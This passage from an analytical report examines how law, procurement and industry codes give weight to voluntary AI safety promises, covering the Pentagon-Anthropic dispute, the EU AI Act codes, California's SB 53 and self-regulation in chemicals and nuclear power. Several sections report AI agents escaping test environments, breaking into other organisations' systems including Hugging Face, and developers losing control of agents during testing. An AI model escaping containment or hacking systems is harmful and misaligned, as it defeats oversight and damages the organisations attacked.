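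On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk in early March.

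The $200 million agreement averaged at most $100 million a year. Anthropic told the court that reinstating the government's measures would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. Most of the pressure therefore came from the government's power to keep other customers away, which no private buyer has.

Two courts have reached different results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. Lin also found that the statute behind the designation did not allow Hegseth to order the wider boycott. But the ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor and end its contracts lawfully. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government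 can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing tasks the contract allowed.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argues that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

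In March, the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using them and had switched to other models. By then, Grok and ChatGPT had joined Google's Gemini on the department's AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit also show that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*).

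The Pentagon has a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, says that a vendor on which missions depend creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. An elected government also has a better claim than a company to decide how a country fights, and Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon. This justifies buying from another vendor, but it much less clearly justifies barring military suppliers from using Claude for unrelated work, such as an army caterer writing menus.

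The result is discouraging for anyone relying on voluntary safeguards, even if Anthropic eventually wins. The company kept its two limits, but the Pentagon no longer uses the product they applied to. Official approvals did not protect the company either. Before the dispute, it had passed an 18-month vetting process for a top-secret clearance and had received the highest level of federal cloud security authorisation for unclassified work. Those approvals covered security, but the dispute was about who decides how to use the model.

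### How cities and companies actually buy

Few buyers have anything like the Pentagon's power. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven American cities. They found that city departments often obtained AI without a competitive tender, for example by accepting a free trial or making a purchase too small to require one. If tenders were required only above $50,000, a manager could buy a CV-screening tool for $900 a month, or $10,800 a year, and use it on thousands of applicants without anyone asking for a certificate, an audit report or a test.

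Free trials also leave the city with less leverage. It pays nothing, so it cannot withhold payment, and by the time somebody proposes a contract, the recruiters may not want to give the tool up. Cities also have little bargaining power with large vendors, which may decline to change their standard terms or answer detailed questions for one small customer. Nineteen interviews can't show how common each route is across the country, but they do show that even an excellent model clause can go unused.

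An older study, *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), found similar weakness in the information governments got from their suppliers. Brauneis and Goodman sent 42 public records requests to authorities in 23 states about six kinds of predictive software, and seldom received enough to understand how the software worked. Some contractors claimed trade secrecy, and many authorities had not required suitable disclosure when they bought the software, which limited what they could later give to a journalist or a rejected applicant.

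Private companies use much the same methods with fewer formalities. A bank that wants to rent the CV tool would probably send the vendor a questionnaire asking which model it uses, who has tested it and what certificates it holds. The answers are useful if the contract makes the vendor liable for false ones; otherwise they are little more than marketing. The EU's model clauses are also becoming a reference for private contracts, according to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*. An insurer may ask similar questions before it covers the bank against discrimination claims. Private buyers can move faster than a city because they don't have to run a tender, but they mostly protect themselves. A bank will bargain hard over leaks of its own data but may care less about applicants it never meets.

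### Can a contract do a regulator's work?

Sanchez-Graells makes the strongest case against relying on procurement, notably in the 2024 article *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*. The argument is that if a government sets only broad goals for AI and leaves the details to contracts, each public buyer has to act as a regulator, deciding how much bias is tolerable, how to measure it and whether the evidence is good enough. Most buyers lack the expertise, so they fall back on industry standards and vendors' claims about themselves. The companies that were supposed to be controlled then end up writing the rules in the buyers' contracts.

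The buyer also has a conflict of interest. The city wants to cut its recruiters' workload and has announced that the tool will be running by June. If a test in May shows that applicants from one district do badly, the officials who promised the launch must decide whether to postpone it. Sanchez-Graells therefore proposes that an independent public authority set binding requirements and approve the use of AI in the public sector.

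Much of the evidence supports this. The EU's clauses leave the vendor to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the cities in Johnson's study often could not get answers. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits than its supplier did, so relying on the buyer to protect the public would have reduced protection in that case.

Supporters of contract terms can best reply by comparing buyers with real regulators. The department that enforces New York City's law on hiring tools missed most of the possible breaches that state auditors found. An independent authority could be just as short of staff. A buyer can write a contract this year that requires a test on its own applicants before anyone gets hurt. It also knows things that a general regulator doesn't, such as which bus routes are always late.

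Buyers can solve part of the expertise problem by working together. San José started the GovAI Coalition in 2023, through which public agencies share standard questions for vendors and standard contract terms. Cooperation also gives vendors more reason to get certified. A vendor would not spend €40,000 on certification to gain an €18,000 advantage in one tender, but it would if three cities each offered that advantage. A central purchasing body could also test a tool once for fifty cities.

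This reply is a good defence of careful buying, and it weakens the claim that contracts are useless without a regulator. But it does not resolve the conflict of interest, because fifty cities that all want to save money on recruitment share the same temptation. A city's contract also does not cover people who deal with the vendor's other customers. The vendor could drop the lateness measure for the city and keep selling the old version to a supermarket, whose applicants would depend on the supermarket having asked the same questions.

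## How the law gives voluntary codes and certificates legal effect

Unlike a single buyer, a legislature can give a code or certificate consequences that apply whoever the customer is. It can accept adherence to a code as evidence that a company obeys the law, or let regulators punish a company for breaking a promise it advertised. It can also require a developer to follow its own safety policy, or protect a company from liability if it followed a recognised standard. These routes differ considerably in how much of the rule the company writes.

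### A code as proof of compliance

The EU AI Act places binding duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 53, most of them must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones, to test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

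The Act does not specify how much of this is enough. A developer could assess the risk of biological weapons in an afternoon or spend six months on laboratory trials. Article 56 therefore provides for a code of practice, which works in four steps:

1. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, organises the drafting. Independent experts led it for the first code, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.
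2. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, decide whether the code is adequate. They endorsed this one.
3. A provider signs a form, usually through a senior executive.
4. The provider follows the code, and points to it when the AI Office asks how it complies.

The code has three chapters, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The transparency and copyright chapters are for every provider and correspond to Article 53. The safety and security chapter is for the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

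Signing the code mainly makes enforcement more predictable. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promises to "focus its enforcement on monitoring their adherence to the code", so signatories know roughly what officials will look for. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, according to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an article written while the code was still being drafted. A company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance by other means, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and can expect more requests for information. But following the code does not conclusively prove compliance. The Commission still judges each case, and it could find that a developer followed the entire safety chapter but missed a risk that Article 55 required it to reduce.

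Euronews (2025) reported that August that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It also mentioned xAI, which signed only the safety chapter and so must show by other means that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list. Meta refused to sign, which does not exempt it from the Act. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025).

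For the first year the AI Office had no power to enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents, get access to models, require corrections and, in serious cases, ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

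Fines will probably be rare at first. The AI Office says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it questions the company informally. Companies also generally have until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before August 2025.

### Stronger and weaker instruments in the same Act

The AI Act uses three kinds of privately written or jointly written text, and they have very different legal effects:

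| Instrument | Who writes it | What a company earns by following it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | A presumption that it meets the duties the standard covers |
| Code of practice | Independent experts, with providers and others, organised by the AI Office | An accepted way to show compliance, short of conclusive proof |
| Code of conduct under Article 95 | Companies or their associations, sometimes with outsiders | No legal advantage |

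Hiring tools count as high-risk under the Act, so the vendor of the CV-ranking tool would mostly deal with harmonised standards. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a tool that meets the standard is presumed to conform to the requirements it covers. A regulator who suspects that the tool is unlawful then has to show why, even though it meets the standard. A vendor that ignored the standard would have to prove in full that its tool complies. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create this presumption, because that standard is not harmonised under the Act.

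The Commission has not requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models. If it publishes one, providers will no longer be able to rely on the code of practice, so the code is formally temporary.

A 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, partly because the harmonised standards were not ready. The duties for hiring tools now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI inside products such as machinery start on 2 August 2028. A drawback of letting private bodies write the detail is that their delays can also delay the law. Job applicants whom a hiring tool ranks low have to wait another 16 months for protections that the European Parliament approved in 2024.

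Article 95, whose amended text appears in *Codes of Conduct for Voluntary Application of Specific Requirements*, is much weaker. It tells the AI Office and the member states to encourage codes under which companies apply some of the high-risk rules to AI that is not high-risk. It also covers codes on subjects like energy use, AI literacy and accessibility for people with disabilities. These codes are supposed to have clear objectives and indicators for measuring them, which the White House Accord lacks. But the AI Act has no penalty for a company that signs a code and ignores it.

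A second code of practice applies the middle option to narrower duties. Article 50 requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in machine-readable form, and those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. Six independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* for these duties, with more than 187 participants. The Commission published it on 10 June 2026 and has since endorsed it. One section covers machine-readable marks in audio, images, video and text, and the other covers the labels that people see, including an optional EU icon.

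The Commission stresses that this code adds no obligations to the Act, and it separates compulsory measures from voluntary ones, perhaps in response to Meta's complaint about the earlier code. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. The White House signatories scored best on their promise to mark AI-generated media, so large companies may not have to change much, and the law should make more difference to companies that never promised anything.

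### Industry's influence on the codes

Critics object that this arrangement lets companies shape the rules that bind them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the discretion the Act leaves to providers, together with industry's role in writing standards, could weaken its constraints on AI agents. The code's history partly supports this objection. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed statutory rules for these models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Codes of practice then entered the Act during its final, closed-door negotiations. While the experts were drafting the first code, providers attended separate workshops as well as the general meetings. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* also describes intense lobbying and a split between providers who preferred to assess themselves and civil society groups who wanted mandatory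 external audits.

Meta complained that the code required too much. That complaint and the opposite one, that the code leaves the important judgement to companies, could both be right. Under the safety chapter, for example, a developer writes detailed reports for the AI Office but sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable.

The usual reply is that the law still binds companies that don't sign. This addresses the fear that developers can escape by staying out, which is the main weakness of every pledge from the White House commitments to the Paris Call. It does less to address the worry about influence, because if the AI Office judges signatories mainly by the code, the code becomes in practice what the law requires of them, whoever wrote it.

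The Commission could have refused to endorse a weak code and written common rules itself, which gave providers a reason to take the drafting seriously. It can also give a code "general validity" across the EU, although the Act does not define what that would mean for companies that never signed. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* warns that a company may decline to sign because it expects officials to check signatories first. To prevent this, the AI Office would have to question non-signatories at least as closely as signatories, or signing would put companies at a disadvantage.

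### Two signatories under scrutiny

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the full code, and they may become the first companies that the Commission formally investigates under these rules. In October 2026 the Commission asked both companies for information about the incidents in which their models left test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

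It is unclear whether the Act applies, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and these models were in testing. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised this doubt in October, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were contesting the Act's reach at the time. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting round the exemption by treating the break-ins as evidence that the companies assessed risks badly during internal research. If that argument fails, the Act will do little to regulate a kind of accident that has already happened several times. The code the companies signed would not help either, because it can only be used to show compliance with duties that the Act imposes.

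### When a broken promise counts as deception

Deception law can apply to voluntary promises about AI without a special AI statute. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce", and the FTC has long applied it to promises that no law required, as in its complaint against the privacy seal company TRUSTe. The agency must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, and that it was likely to affect their choices. It does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

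Most cases end in a settlement, often with no fine for the first deception. The company accepts an order that typically lasts 20 years, and breaking the order can cost it more than $50,000 per violation.

In December 2024 the FTC settled with IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition software as free of gender and racial bias. The agency alleged that the company lacked evidence for this claim, and that it had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions of faces it had advertised. The vendor of the CV tool would risk similar action if it advertised its ranking as free of bias, but would run hardly any risk if it said it was "committed to fairness".

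The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices makes this distinction explicit. Under Article 6, breaking a code of conduct can be a misleading practice if three conditions hold:

- The commitment is firm and somebody can verify it, so it is more than an aspiration.
- The company has told customers that the code binds it.
- The breach is likely to lead an average consumer to a different decision.

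A promise to publish a roadmap by a certain date would meet the first condition, but the White House Accord's promise of "robust internal controls" would not. The directive's outright ban on false claims about codes and marks is stricter because it applies even if the claim influenced no one. Since 27 September 2026, the directive has also banned sustainability labels that are not backed by a certification scheme or a public authority. The definition of these labels covers social as well as environmental qualities, so the ban might apply to a "fair AI" seal that a company designed for its own website, although no court has decided this.

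Deception law leaves a gap in the hiring example. The EU directive protects consumers, but the city is not a consumer, and neither is the rejected applicant, who buys nothing from the vendor. Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. In December 2025 the FTC withdrew its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, and cited the Trump administration's AI plan as a reason.

American states have their own deception laws and have used them more aggressively. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's deceptive practices act and several other laws, seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). California followed in November with a case that bears more directly on voluntary promises. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured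 the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

No court has ruled on these allegations. The complaint relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. If OpenAI had never mentioned its safeguards, the claim that it misled people would largely disappear, but the claim that its testing endangered them would remain. A country that relied only on deception law would therefore give developers a reason to keep quiet about safety.

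The state also used its powers to question the company. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But those powers have limits, and the state complained that OpenAI answered its September investigative subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and heavily redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

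### California's duty to follow one's own rules

California also has a law written for this purpose, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. It took effect in January 2026, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. They must:

1. publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage,
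2. follow that framework,
3. publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons, and
4. avoid false or misleading statements about those risks or about their own compliance.

Developers also have to report certain serious incidents to the state. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company with annual sales of $20 billion, that is 0.005% of sales, while the EU can fine it up to 3%. A court could count several violations, but it would have to count 600 to reach the EU's maximum.

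SB 53 makes a voluntary policy binding without prescribing its contents. Its first public test came within weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated as a "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against misbehaviour by such a model and that the company had not implemented them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It had explained its reading in the safety report released with the model. The company admitted that it had no definitive test of whether a model can work independently for long, and relied on substitutes.

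The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so it is unclear which reading would prevail. But the dispute shows a weakness in the design, because OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, and ran the tests that determined whether it applied. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no equivalent provision, and adding one would give developers a good reason to write their rules clearly.

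Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, summed up the law's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". The law therefore holds companies that promise more to a stricter standard. If one developer promises to test every model for a month but stops after three weeks, and another promises two days and keeps its word, only the first has broken the law, even though it did about ten times as much testing. This makes the quiet weakening of frameworks that Zhu measured more attractive, since a company can now lower its legal risk by promising less. The law's main safeguard against this is the fairly weak duty to explain changes in public.

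The Hugging Face break-in fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement, according to Politico's reporting in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. For instance, developers must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. This gap helps explain why California's lawsuit cites older and more general laws.

In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. The proposal was limited to conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, so an agent that only used somebody's computing power without permission might not count. Still, OpenAI was asking the state to require a kind of disclosure it had made voluntarily, and a company that reports its accidents has an interest in making its competitors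 report theirs.

Enforcement will also depend on staff. California's attorney general plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. These hires should help with disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, which a lawyer cannot settle just by reading the framework.

### A standard as a shield

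A safe harbour protects a company that follows a standard from some liability. Texas has one in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026. A company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially following a risk framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or another recognised framework. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably qualify. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and companies get 60 days to fix a violation first. Penalties range from $10,000 for a violation the company could have fixed to $200,000 for one it could not.

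The CV vendor would hardly need this protection, because it has probably not broken the Texas law. The law bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a worse result for one group does not prove intent by itself. The vendor did not intend its lateness measure to disadvantage anyone.

Colorado's 2024 law offered companies a more valuable defense because it imposed a more demanding duty. They had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, intentional or not. A company that found and fixed a violation could defend itself by showing that it otherwise followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. This was one of the clearest examples of a state giving legal weight to a private management standard.

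The Colorado AI Act never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, after growing concern about overregulation. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says it also drops the requirement for impact assessments. Following a recognised framework is no longer a statutory defence, according to GLACIS, a company that sells compliance services. That defence was useful only while the duty existed, so a Colorado vendor that was considering certification for legal reasons now has much less incentive to pay for it.

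The remaining provisions mostly serve the individual. From 1 January 2027, companies will have to tell applicants before using such a tool, and give those they reject an explanation and a right to appeal. For the applicant with the long commute, these rights may be more useful than a vendor's certificate. But she may have to wait for them. Faegre Drinker reports that a court order in a lawsuit by xAI has put enforcement on hold, and that the attorney general still has to write rules.

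### When the shield becomes a ceiling

The main worry about safe harbours is that a private standard becomes the most that anyone does. An invented example shows when this would happen. A company sells a tool that could cause €10 million of harm, and without precautions the chance of that is 10%. Following the recognised standard costs €150,000 and lowers the chance to 5%. Stricter precautions cost €350,000 in total and lower it to 1%. The table adds the cost of each choice to the compensation that the company can expect to pay:

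| Situation | No precautions | Standard | Strict | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims always win compensation, no safe harbour | €1,000,000 | €650,000 | €450,000 | Strict |
| Victims always win, unless the company followed the standard | €1,000,000 | €150,000 | €350,000 | Standard |
| Victims win one time in five, no safe harbour | €200,000 | €250,000 | €370,000 | None |
| Victims win one time in five, unless the company followed the standard | €200,000 | €150,000 | €350,000 | Standard |

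The worry is justified where victims reliably win, because the safe harbour leads the company to do only what the standard requires, which raises the chance of harm from 1% to 5%. But where victims rarely win, the same safe harbour lowers the chance from 10% to 5%, because it gives a company that would otherwise have done nothing a reason to meet the standard.

This suggests that a safe harbour makes more sense for hiring tools, whose victims seldom learn why they were rejected, than for break-ins by AI agents, which a hacked company can often trace. The benefit also depends on whether the standard reduces harm. If it only improves paperwork and the chance of harm stays at 10%, the company would still buy the certificate, and the few victims who would have won compensation would get nothing. There is little evidence on how far ISO/IEC 42001 reduces harm, so a legislature that makes compliance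 with it a complete defence is taking a considerable risk.

Weaker legal protection avoids some of this. If following the standard only counts as evidence of reasonable care, victims can still try to show that the company should have done more. In the first situation, strict precautions would still be the cheapest choice if victims could overcome that evidence more than half the time. The EU's code of practice is closer to this model, since following it helps a company but isn't conclusive.

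Some bills would let private verifiers set the standard. Under an early version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, the attorney general would have licensed private organisations to certify AI models, and developers could have used the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Supporters of this approach argue that private experts can update their requirements faster than a legislature can, and that the state keeps control because it can revoke a verifier's licence.

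The incentives are still worrying. In the table, the safe harbour saves a company up to €300,000 when victims reliably win, so developers would pay well for the most lenient licensed verifier. Ordinary certifiers already face this temptation, but a lenient one can usually do no worse than mislead buyers. A lenient verifier under such a bill could also take away an injured person's claim for compensation.

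The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed a version in which governments would require companies to hire a licensed private regulator and would judge those regulators by results. Because taking part would be mandatory, companies would not need the promise of immunity as an incentive. Connecticut's pilot programme and the FRONTIER Act in Congress also rely on independent verifiers. Legislators could test such verifiers for a few years before deciding whether courts should give their certificates any weight.

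## When self-regulation has worked in other industries

Fines, safe harbours and deception law change what a company stands to lose when it breaks a voluntary promise. Chemical makers, factories and nuclear power plants have worked under voluntary codes for decades, some backed by strong penalties and some by none. Their experience gives a rough idea of how much the penalties matter.

### When a costly promise holds

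A company that cares only about money keeps a promise when

cost of keeping it < chance of getting caught × loss if caught

Suppose a developer has promised an extra month of safety tests, and keeping the promise costs €50 million. If it breaks the promise, there is a 20% chance that outsiders will find out, which would cost it €100 million in lost business. The expected loss is €20 million, less than the cost of the tests, so the developer skips them.

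Suppose the breach also violates a law that allows a fine of 3% of turnover, as the EU's does for general-purpose models, and the developer has a turnover of €20 billion. The €600 million fine raises the total loss to €700 million and the expected loss to €140 million, so the developer runs the tests. The fine lowers the chance of discovery needed to make the developer run them from over 50% to just over 7%.

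This assumes that the regulator always imposes the full fine. If it fines only one in ten of the companies that get caught, the expected loss drops to €32 million, which is again too little for the promise to hold. The regulator would have to fine more than one in four.

Managers also keep some promises out of conscience or habit, or because doing so saves money. But the condition fits the White House scores, where companies did best on promises that were cheap to keep and visible.

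### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with a code, Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed themselves each year, no outsider had to check the results, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

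In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether the code reduced pollution. They used official records of toxic emissions from 3,606 American chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, and gave more weight to the more poisonous chemicals. They compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product.

Members improved no faster than non-members. In some of King and Lenox's statistical models they improved more slowly, though this difference disappeared when the models controlled for fixed differences between plants and firms. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to belong, much as untrustworthy websites were more likely to carry TRUSTe's privacy seal. Over the same decade, the industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half. The association could have presented that as proof that its code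 worked, even though non-members improved at least as fast.

Two later studies had mixed results. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the kind of company that joins. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. However, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A different statistical method gave only 0.66 fewer accidents, so the size of the benefit is quite uncertain.

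The condition above suggests why a code might reduce accidents without reducing pollution. An explosion can destroy the company's own plant, so the company has a reason to prevent one even if nobody checks whether it follows the code. Much of the harm from toxic emissions falls on other people. If AI codes work the same way, they would do more to stop agents from damaging a developer's own systems than to protect job applicants from a biased ranking tool.

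These results are for the code without outside checks. Independent certification became compulsory for all participants in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, which studied accidents before and after that change.

### ISO 14001 and clean-air rules

ISO 14001 is roughly the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. It requires a company to plan, assign responsibilities and correct problems, but sets no pollution limit. Around 2000, getting a plant ready and audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000.

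In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash examined 3,709 American plants subject to clean-air law, 151 of which had the certificate. They measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each plant spent in violation of the law. Certified plants were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, but the groups differed from the start because plants with a middling record were the most likely to join. After adjusting for this and for each plant's history, the researchers estimated that certification reduced the time in violation by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

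Most of that effect comes from the adjustment, which rests on assumptions that nobody can fully test. One is that a plant's emissions affect its legal compliance only by influencing whether it joins. Still, several other versions of the analysis gave similar results. In a later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski also report that certified plants pollute less on average.

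Potoski and Prakash suspect ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care because of its outside audits. Managers and regulators told them the audits discouraged companies from joining and then doing nothing. A good management system may also help a company that breaks rules out of ignorance, because it requires someone to find out what the rules are.

This is encouraging for ISO/IEC 42001, but the benefit the researchers measured was better compliance with a law. Plants that government inspectors visited more often were also more likely to get certified. Potoski and Prakash say they do not claim that voluntary rules can replace mandatory ones, or that ISO 14001 would still work if the law were weaker. A country with no AI law would have no such legal standard for an AI certificate to help companies meet.

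### Nuclear plants and the power behind their inspectors

The strongest example of self-regulation comes from American nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies.

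An INPO team of about 20 people inspects each site every two years. Some are permanent staff and the others are on loan from the industry, including people from other companies who join for a single inspection. The team spends two weeks preparing and two weeks at the plant, then gives it a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president reads out every grade to the companies' chief executives in a closed room, and any chief executive whose plant got a 4 must immediately explain why.

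INPO can hire good inspectors because it pays industry salaries. Its budget was $99 million in 2010, and each company contributed according to how many reactors it owned.

The grades stay secret from the public, which would usually be a serious weakness. Here, though, several of the people who learn them can make a bad plant pay:

- The companies' shared insurer can see the grades and charges the best plants less. A company that left INPO would probably lose its cover.
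- INPO tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, about serious problems at particular plants, and the NRC can close a plant.
- The other chief executives have money at stake. Under a federal liability law, the Price-Anderson Act, nuclear plants are in effect one another's insurers, as the blogger Devanney points out.

These pressures combined at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems, including employees asleep on the job. INPO found the owner's response unsatisfactory, so it sent more inspectors and stronger letters. Its concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant down. The owner then wrote a recovery plan. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned the plan as seriously flawed, and several top executives lost their jobs.

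The evidence that INPO made plants safer is less rigorous than the studies of chemical plants and ISO 14001. Every company joined, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the regulator was active throughout. The oil spill commission gave INPO part of the credit for large improvements, including fewer emergency shutdowns. It also noted that the Union of Concerned Scientists had criticised some inspections as too gentle and questioned whether inspectors paid by the industry can be impartial.

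The arrangement is now under some strain. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported in April that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. One start-up said it was too early to commit fully without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO itself (*TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, Nuclear News, 2026).

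The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) plans fewer inspections, and its chair has justified this partly by citing the nuclear industry's strong safety culture. That argument is risky if the threat of NRC action is one reason the culture is strong.

### The shadow of the state

Companies tend to regulate themselves best when they expect the state to step in if they don't. Researchers call this the shadow of the state.

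The threat of a new law motivates an industry as a whole more than it motivates any single company. Suppose ten developers share a code, and a strict new law would cost each of them €200 million. If outsiders discover a breach, the chance of such a law rises by 50 percentage points. With a 20% chance of discovery, one developer's breach has an expected cost of €200 million across the ten, but only €20 million of that falls on the developer that commits it. Adding the €20 million of expected reputational loss from the earlier example brings that developer's expected cost to €40 million, which is still less than the €50 million it saves.

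The industry therefore has good reason to write a code that each member has good reason to break. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, makes the same point about collective costs and lists free riding among the resulting problems. INPO largely solved free riding by giving competitors, insurers and the regulator ways to punish individual plants.

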